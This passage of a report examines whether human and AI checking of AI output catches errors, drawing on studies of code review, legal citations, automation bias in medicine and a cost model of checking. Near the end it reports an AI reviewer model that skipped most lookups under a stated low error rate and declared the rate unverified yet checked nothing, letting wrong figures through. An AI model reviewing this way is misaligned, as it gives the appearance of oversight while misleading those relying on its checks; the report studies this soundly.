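| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 34% | 34% |
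| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions of code changes have improved, perhaps because AI writes them when busy programmers would have left them blank. But many programmers now submit code they have not understood, so reviewers must work out what it is for. One developer said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

AI can also do some of the reviewing. Most participants said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues plausibly suggest that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews alone could fill an eight-hour day.

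The median participant spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. If that time had doubled, as the review load did at the company He and colleagues studied, the increase would be three to five hours a week. That is little extra work for nearly twice as many changes, even if some of the extra changes matter little, as long as reviewers still catch the serious errors.

### Waiting times and later defects

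Whether reviewers still catch them is less clear. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers and compares each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use:

| | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
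| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |

The review times mostly measure how long changes wait. They come from systems that track the status of each task, so a change that sits "in review" for four days before someone reads it in ten minutes counts as four days. A fivefold increase in review time therefore does not mean that reviewers work five times as long.

Faros also reports that incidents, such as outages, rose by 243% per pull request, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests per developer by 16%, which would imply that incidents per pull request rose by about 36% if the number of developers stayed the same. The figures may come from different groups of companies. Faros's bug counts are much more consistent with each other.

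Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in showing that they need monitoring. Its comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at these companies over two years. But the rise in bugs suggests that the flat results at the company He and colleagues studied may not be typical.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied code from five coding agents in public projects. It found no surge in rewriting in the first 90 days after projects accepted the code, but projects reversed some agents' work much more often than others'. An average for "AI-generated code" is therefore a poor guide to a particular tool.

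*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that public projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month it examined. Part of the reason may be that agents' pull requests were more often merged without review. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in that way, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so projects seem to save their checking for riskier changes. When people review agents' work, they may have more to discuss. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones.

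### Why a legal citation is slow to confirm

A programmer can at least test AI-generated code by running it. A lawyer who receives a citation from an AI system has to check that the case exists, contains the quoted words, supports the argument and has not since been overturned. Finding the case in a legal database takes seconds, but checking that it supports the argument can require reading the whole judgment.

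Lawyers still have to check the output of specialized legal tools. In early tests reported in *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, although the vendors had advertised them as avoiding the problem. Those products have since changed, but the errors that remain in newer systems may be harder to find. In *Research with AI Agents*, a commentary on scientific work, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) note that models that search the web seldom invent a source. They say that roughly a quarter to a half of citations instead point to a real source on the right topic that does not support the claim.

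Courts have punished lawyers for not checking AI output. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong. One lawyer had used AI to produce an outline, lawyers at the other firm used it to write the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in a brief were fabricated. The court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

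The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that lawyers' duty to check AI output can cancel the benefit of using it. Language models have no reliable connection to the facts, and users cannot see how the models reach an answer, but lawyers must be honest and not mislead the court. The more work they give to AI, the more they have to verify by hand, so the net value will often be negligible.

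The argument is right about the duty but overstates the work it adds, because lawyers who work without AI also have to read the cases they cite. Reading a case that AI suggested is extra work only if the case turns out to be useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brief needs ten cases and that each takes 15 minutes to find and ten to read. That is 250 minutes by hand. If AI suggests ten cases immediately, reading them takes 100 minutes, and replacing each useless one by hand takes another 25. The total is 150 minutes if two cases are useless, 225 if five are, and 250 if six are, which is no faster than working without AI.

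So Yuvaraj's conclusion holds if the AI is wrong often enough, or if finding cases never took much time. An experienced lawyer who already knows the leading cases in a field saves little by having AI list them. The duty to check also varies for work other than citations. The American Bar Association said in a 2024 formal opinion that how much a lawyer needs to verify depends on the tool and the task.

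### Trials of AI in legal work

The trials so far found that AI saved time, mostly on tasks where the evidence was easy to find. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a claim, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but only if the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. The assistant judges whether each requirement is met and highlights the passages it relied on in the original documents, which average about 55 pages per case.

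In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those using an AI assistant took 25.9% less time per requirement and were 6.0% more accurate. This time included reading the recommendation and deciding whether to accept it, so checking did not cancel the saving. The gains were greatest for requirements that involved a long search through the documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

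Courts might use such a tool to check more rather than to save time. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case, while the researchers' assistants took 14 minutes to apply the full guidelines. Cutting that by a quarter would still leave more than twice the time the court now spends. The likely benefit is fewer wrongful judgments. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases where the court had ruled for the creditor and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

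They also describe earlier trials. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments, let some of them use GPT-4, and found large time savings with little change in quality. Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 students to work on legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries saved no time. A careful reader has to read a summary and then check it against the complaint, whereas highlights lead straight to the original words.

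None of these students had to sign a filing and face a judge. A practising lawyer would probably check more and save less time, particularly when the AI cites cases from outside the documents the lawyer already has. The trials refute the general claim that checking cancels the time saved in legal work, but they leave Yuvaraj's argument largely untested for the kind of citations that have led to sanctions.

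### Scientists' hours and their backlog

There are fewer measurements for research than for programming or law. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

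The backlog may have grown because AI helps scientists think of more hypotheses than they can test, while experiments take as long as before. A longer backlog therefore does not mean that checking has used up the seven hours. Scientists may also spend those hours on teaching, writing or coming up with more ideas. Still, the finding shows that saving time at the start of a project need not produce results any sooner. Google has a commercial interest, because it sells AI to scientists.

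Lotz and Wenzel see checking as the bottleneck, because an AI system can return 10 to 50 references in ten minutes but the researcher still has to read them. They used such a system for their own article and read every work they cited. The system occasionally made mistakes, such as one-sided assessments of papers and wrong author names, but they judged that they could not have surveyed such a broad field as quickly without it. Their experience is consistent with the calculation for legal citations, where AI also shortens the search but not the reading.

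AI is expected to save the most time where a machine can do the checking. In SPARK, a system for research on tissue images, a language model proposes measurements and writes the code to make them. The software automatically tries each piece of code on ten sample images and returns any error for correction, up to three times. This saves researchers from debugging by hand, but it does not show whether the measurement means anything, or whether a test written by the AI checks the right thing.

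Some of the checking also falls on people who saved no time, as it does in code review. Lotz and Wenzel describe scientific conferences and funding bodies struggling with the large number of papers and proposals that AI has made easier to write. The time AI saves authors can create extra work for reviewers, which a survey of authors won't measure.

### Why self-reported hours are weak evidence

Surveys of office workers seem to contradict one another. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. But surveys from software vendors suggest that people check a great deal. Workday reported in 2026 that correcting, rewriting and verifying AI output took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved employees. In a survey for the document-software company Foxit, executives estimated that AI saved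 them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent about 4.3 of those hours checking its output.

These findings can all be true, since someone may check a contract carefully and send an email unread. The 66% figure also does not show how often people skip the check. But the vendor figures are too rough to support a conclusion about the net saving. The executives Foxit surveyed had a calculated net gain of 16 minutes a week. If they overestimated the time saved by 10%, that gain becomes a loss. Some may also have subtracted checking time before they answered, so the calculation would count it twice.

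In METR's first trial, developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just finished the work. To estimate time saved, people have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, and they have no record of that.

They may also count work they would not otherwise have done. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median participant claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

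Self-reported time savings also look larger when people don't check the AI's work. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. In a survey, the first would report saving 56 minutes and the second 84, but neither answer would include the time someone else later spends on the two wrong figures left in the unchecked brief.

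## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers miss errors in AI output partly because the AI leads them to check less, and partly because a wrong answer can look right even to someone who checks it. Experiments clearly show that wrong advice misleads professionals, including experienced ones and those trained in AI. Tiredness, lost skill and the rarity of errors probably make the problem worse, but most studies of these factors did not count how many AI errors reviewers missed.

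### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both mistakes partly to attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to the task that a machine usually gets right, which saves effort until the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Language models may strengthen the bias because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, their advice comes with fluent explanations that make it more believable.

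The best-known experiment predates the use of language models in clinics. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Beside each image was a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results:

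| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a far higher share of them were wrong than in systems that hospitals use. No patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice.

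Doctors can make the same mistake with language models, even after training. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

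Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. The adjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points. If it came entirely from the other three cases, the gap in those cases was about 37 points. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. They had also all taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

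In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease. After recording their answers, the doctors saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

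In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. So these doctors looked at the evidence rather than deferring blindly, and usually changed their minds only when it seemed to favour the AI. But the numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously.

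Some reviewers leave an error uncorrected even when it is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list that marked each of five answers right or wrong. The proposed grade was always 5 out of 10, but the correct grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had.

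When a colleague's grade was too low, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the correct one on average. Labelling the proposed grade as the AI's widened that gap by 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, or by about 14% in the raw averages. When the proposed grade was too high, the label made no significant difference. Much of the problem was therefore a reluctance to overrule anyone's grade, and the AI label added to it when the proposed grade was too low. The teachers also had little reason to take care, since the exercise was hypothetical and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

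An earlier experiment with doctors also suggests that the source of advice matters less than one might expect. Gaube and colleagues labelled the same human-written advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels.

### When people trust AI too little

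Other experiments found that professionals gave AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictions to professional radiologists, whose performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on some of the same information.

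In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgment.

Very experienced reviewers may resist some wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, but the results differ enough from those of Dratsch and colleagues to show that experience protects people better in some tasks than in others.

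### Missing what the AI did not flag

When an AI fails to flag a problem, the reviewer has no warning to question. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that its marks affected where they searched. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but Bono's phishing trial found a similar effect. Analysts missed far more malicious emails after the agent had labeled them harmless.

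Reviewers can miss errors in written drafts in the same way. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors used AI drafts to answer 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

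The doctors in the experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), though four faulty drafts are too few for a firm comparison. Omissions ought to be the hardest errors to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a lawyer can find a case missing from a brief only by redoing the research. The doctors had the patient's message in front of them, which may have reminded them what the reply should cover, while a lawyer checking a brief often has no such reminder.

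### Rare errors

Errors were much more common in these experiments than they are in most reviewers' work. Wrong advice made up 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment and half of the recommendations that one group received in Qazi and colleagues' experiment. A security analyst may read hundreds of correct recommendations for each wrong one, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

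People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed roughly quadrupled.

One cause is habit. A person who almost always answers "nothing there" starts to give that answer quickly, sometimes before finishing the search. People also seem to want stronger evidence before they report something rare, a change in what Woods called the response criterion. This would explain why misses rise and false alarms fall when targets are rare, as happened with people who labelled medical images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026).

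The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This remedy also increased false alarms.

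Experts miss more in their daily work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

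Researchers do not yet seem to have shown the effect directly for people who check AI output. A direct test would place the same wrong recommendations among many correct ones and among few, then compare how many the reviewers caught. *The message matters* comes close because it studied searches for rare cancers using computer-generated marks, but the cancers were rare, not the computer's mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, reports an experiment with 577 people in which the AI's error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors relied on the AI less. That fits the idea that reviewers are less careful when errors are rare, although even the lowest rate tested was high for many real systems.

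The effect probably applies to AI review. Wrong closures in the invented alert example were about as rare as cancers in North American breast screening. An analyst also may not know what kind of mistake to expect, whereas a baggage screener knows what a knife looks like. But an analyst can sometimes check a recommendation against a record that settles the matter, which a radiologist reading an image usually can't do.

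Even if reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, fewer errors can get through as AI improves. Suppose 300 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors, so 60 get through. If a better system makes only 10 errors and the reviewer misses 60% of them, 6 get through.

Adding reviewers does not always help, because rarity affects them all in a similar way. When *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* combined several people's labels, the groups usually missed fewer targets than individuals did. But where targets made up 10% of the images and individuals missed more than half of them, the groups missed even more, because a majority vote misses any target that most people miss.

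AI can also change how often problems appear in the work a person reviews. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting mammograms by risk may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing. In the MASAI trial, nearly all the cancers radiologists found were in examinations with higher AI risk scores, so the low-prevalence effect should be strongest among examinations with low scores.

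### Fatigue from oversight

Checking uses limited attention and working memory, so a tired reviewer may skip steps or accept an answer too soon. The most widely reported evidence on AI and fatigue is Bedard, Kropp and colleagues' *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a March 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers whose tools needed little.

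The researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the participants who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it. Their scores for how often they made minor mistakes were 11% higher than other users' scores, and their scores for major mistakes were 39% higher. Participants reported their own mistakes in their work generally, so the scores don't show how many AI errors they missed.

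The survey questioned participants only once, so it can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may have more AI to monitor and more reasons to be tired. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* quotes the survey's question about brain fry, which asked about fatigue "that results from" AI use, so participants had to judge the cause themselves. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI and has an interest in problems that better management can solve.

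Some of the results also fit poorly with the idea that checking is the main cause of brain fry. Only 6% of workers in legal roles reported it, compared with 26% in marketing, even though lawyers have an unusually strict duty to verify what they file. This may be because lawyers used AI less.

People who used AI to cut the time they spent on routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who did not. Burnout is exhaustion from long-term stress at work, whereas brain fry is a shorter-lived strain on attention, so a person could have less burnout but more brain fry. This may help explain why many security professionals in ISC2's survey reported both more checking and less stress.

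Time pressure is easier to test than fatigue. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read tissue samples with help from an AI. In about 7% of cases, they made an error they probably would not have made without the AI, which is the purest form of automation bias. Time pressure did not make these errors significantly more common, but it did move people's answers closer to the AI's wrong answer. Because there were few such errors, the experiment could have missed an effect on their frequency. A similar test of fatigue would give reviewers comparable planted errors at the start and end of a shift.

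### Loss of skill

A rested reviewer may still miss an error for lack of practice. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It included only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after.

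The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for other factors.

*Augmentation or erosion* points out that there was no comparison group. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, or the rate may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Experienced doctors are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. If AI did cause the drop, it is more likely that they had become used to waiting for the highlights and searched less actively. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

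The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. The two are related, because a doctor has to find an adenoma unaided whenever the AI misses it. Randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, so a hospital could find more adenomas overall while its doctors became less able to notice the ones the AI missed.

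### How juniors learn to check

Juniors who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skills that senior professionals can lose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

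Less experienced staff may gain most from AI when it is right, but they are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Employers thus have good reason to give AI to juniors, but biased suggestions removed much of the improvement in that study.

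Familiarity with technology does not seem to make up for a lack of expertise. In the grading experiment, the AI label clearly affected younger teachers and those who rated their technical skills highly, but had little effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they do not suggest that confident users of technology make better reviewers.

People usually need practice in working out answers themselves, and finding out which were right, before they can recognise a wrong one. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model simply to get answers may form fewer hypotheses of their own. This is mostly a concern rather than a measured effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot of a lecture and an AI chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at this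 stage of training is still limited.

One reasonable approach is for juniors to keep doing some cases by hand. A trainee in a SOC could investigate an alert before opening the AI agent's draft, then go over any differences with a senior analyst, getting feedback that ordinary triage often doesn't provide. This uses some of the time AI was supposed to save, and nobody yet knows how many cases a junior needs to do by hand.

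### Errors nobody looked for and errors nobody recognised

A reviewer may miss an error by not looking at the evidence, or by looking at it and not seeing what is wrong. The experiment with patient messages probably includes both. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. They missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts overall, so they must have edited another 20% to 30% and left the error in. Doctors who edited a draft had read at least part of it, and some who sent a draft unedited may also have read it carefully.

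Reviewers sometimes miss errors because they do not check at all, as in legal cases such as *Lacey v. State Farm*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes another case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented citations nor the trial court noticed them. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cited cases did not exist.

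More time, a shorter queue or a reward for careful checking could help in such cases. These changes would do less for the doctors who read CORA's sources and wrongly concluded that they supported its answer. Those doctors needed more knowledge of the subject, clearer evidence or a second opinion from someone who had not seen the AI's answer. The teachers who could see that a grade was wrong may have needed more confidence that they were entitled to change it. When a draft leaves something out, reading it more carefully may not help, because the reviewer has to look for the missing information elsewhere.

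A security team can get some idea of why its analysts miss errors by recording whether they open the evidence behind a recommendation. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes the alert about the lecturer's laptop. If the analyst never opened the log search, the team should find out whether the queue was too long or the agent's "high confidence" label had discouraged checking. If the analyst opened the search but didn't notice that it covered the wrong hour, a reminder to check every alert would not have prevented the mistake.

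## How much checking is worth its cost?

A reviewer should keep checking a recommendation only while another minute of checking is likely to save more than a minute of later work. In a simple quantitative model of this rule, the ideal check gets shorter as AI improves, but about as many errors get through until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The model assumes that reviewers weigh the full consequences of a missed error, but they often bear only part of them. Economic theory suggests that paying reviewers to stay alert gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

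### Checking as a search

Lijo models checking as a search for an error that may not be there. The mathematics comes from B. O. Koopman, who developed it for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a reviewer looks steadily, with no idea where the error is, the chance of not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/k). Here k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is present. The model needs three more quantities:

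- q, the error rate
- R, the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds
- c, the minutes of work that an escaped error causes later

After V minutes of checking, the chance that a draft contains an error the reviewer has not found is q × e^(−V/k). If there is one, the reviewer has roughly a 1/k chance of finding it in the next minute, which would save c − R minutes. The first minute of checking is therefore expected to save q(c − R)/k minutes, which is more than the minute it takes only if q is above k/(c − R), the threshold error rate.

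If the chance of an unfound error is above the threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until it falls to the threshold. This takes k × ln(q ÷ threshold) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The last two columns of the table add up checking, repairs and the later cost of escaped errors:

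| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 100 drafts | Total cost per draft, unchecked | Total cost per draft, best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85 | 180 min | 26 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85 | 60 min | 18 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85 | 6.0 min | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5 | 3 min | 3 min |

Escaped errors stay at 0.85% in the first three rows because the reviewer always stops at the same remaining risk, which takes longer to reach with a worse AI. Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% saves more than 11 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't make the finished work more reliable. At 1%, checking is barely worthwhile, since it saves about four seconds per draft overall.

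Making errors easier to find can save time and improve the finished work. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42% and half as many errors escape. At a 10% error rate, the best check shortens to about 8 minutes, but at 1% it lengthens from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 because each minute of checking accomplishes more.

The same calculation applies to the invented set of 1,000 alerts, in which 3 of the 943 recommended closures were wrong, an error rate of 0.32%. If a wrong closure takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, checking is worthwhile only if a missed attack means losing more than about 26 hours of work. If it means losing 100 hours, the best checking time is nearly 7 minutes per closure, or 105 hours for all 943, and would catch about two of the three attacks. That much checking is worthwhile by this calculation, but few SOCs have 105 spare hours for every 1,000 alerts.

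### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time, so the reviewer checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including the time no longer spent on repairs. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds an average of about 46 minutes of later work per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

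A timesheet would show only the 12 minutes saved, because someone else usually does the later work. Too much distrust wastes much less time than too much trust. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses about 7 minutes per draft, so a reviewer who is unsure should assume the higher error rate.

### How much evidence it takes to stop checking

A team can stop checking when the error rate is below the threshold, but it has to estimate that rate from drafts it has checked. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it needs to check 352 drafts in a row thoroughly without finding an error, because the chance of finding none at a true rate of 0.85% would be just under 5%.

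An AI that is wrong once in a thousand drafts would pass this test only about 70% of the time. One that is wrong eight times in a thousand is good enough but would nearly always fail. The result applies only to the kind of task the team audited, and a vendor's update can make it out of date.

A SOC can collect 352 alerts about software updates quickly, but a small law firm may take years to write that many briefs. A team also needs more audits when mistakes are more serious. If a missed attack would take up 100 hours of work, the threshold falls to 0.08% and the team needs about 3,600 clean audits.

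### What happens when the assumptions fail

In the model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and reviewers never "correct" something that was right. Reviewers also decide in advance how long to check. If they stop at the first error instead, slightly more errors get through with a better AI. Lijo calculates that 0.84% of drafts then go out wrong when the error rate is 2%, compared with 0.60% when it is 30%.

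The formula for checking time also depends on the search law. Lijo tried two alternatives, one in which errors get harder to find as the search goes on and one in which they get easier. The logarithmic rule failed in both, and the rate of escaped errors changed with the AI's error rate. Trusting the AI too much still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and made no difference in the other.

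The least realistic assumption may be that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any error. More time might not have helped the doctors who misjudged CORA's sources, for example. If 10% of drafts contain an error and a reviewer can recognise only 80% of errors, at least 2% of drafts will go out with an error, however long the reviewer spends checking. In that case, a more accurate AI does make the finished work more reliable. And if people find errors more slowly when errors are rare, as the low-prevalence effect suggests, k rises as the AI improves.

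### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from the accounts of three companies. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes by this count, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

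When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it looked up all nine lines in every review. The model predicts a gradual increase instead.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but the reviewer was told that only 3% were. It made no lookups on 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the 40. When told the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief later.

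The reviewer failed because it didn't look up the lines that exposed errors. Whenever it did look one up, it corrected the error. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

These results matter for companies that use one AI to check another, but they are weak evidence about people, who rarely get the costs in writing and don't do the arithmetic so literally. The experiment was also small and used one reviewer model.

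It did include an example of wasted checking. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, about twice as many clean audits as the stakes required. When the reviewer model had no information about that record, it checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing a brief took 3.2 times as long as having the reviewer model write it.

### How review limits speed

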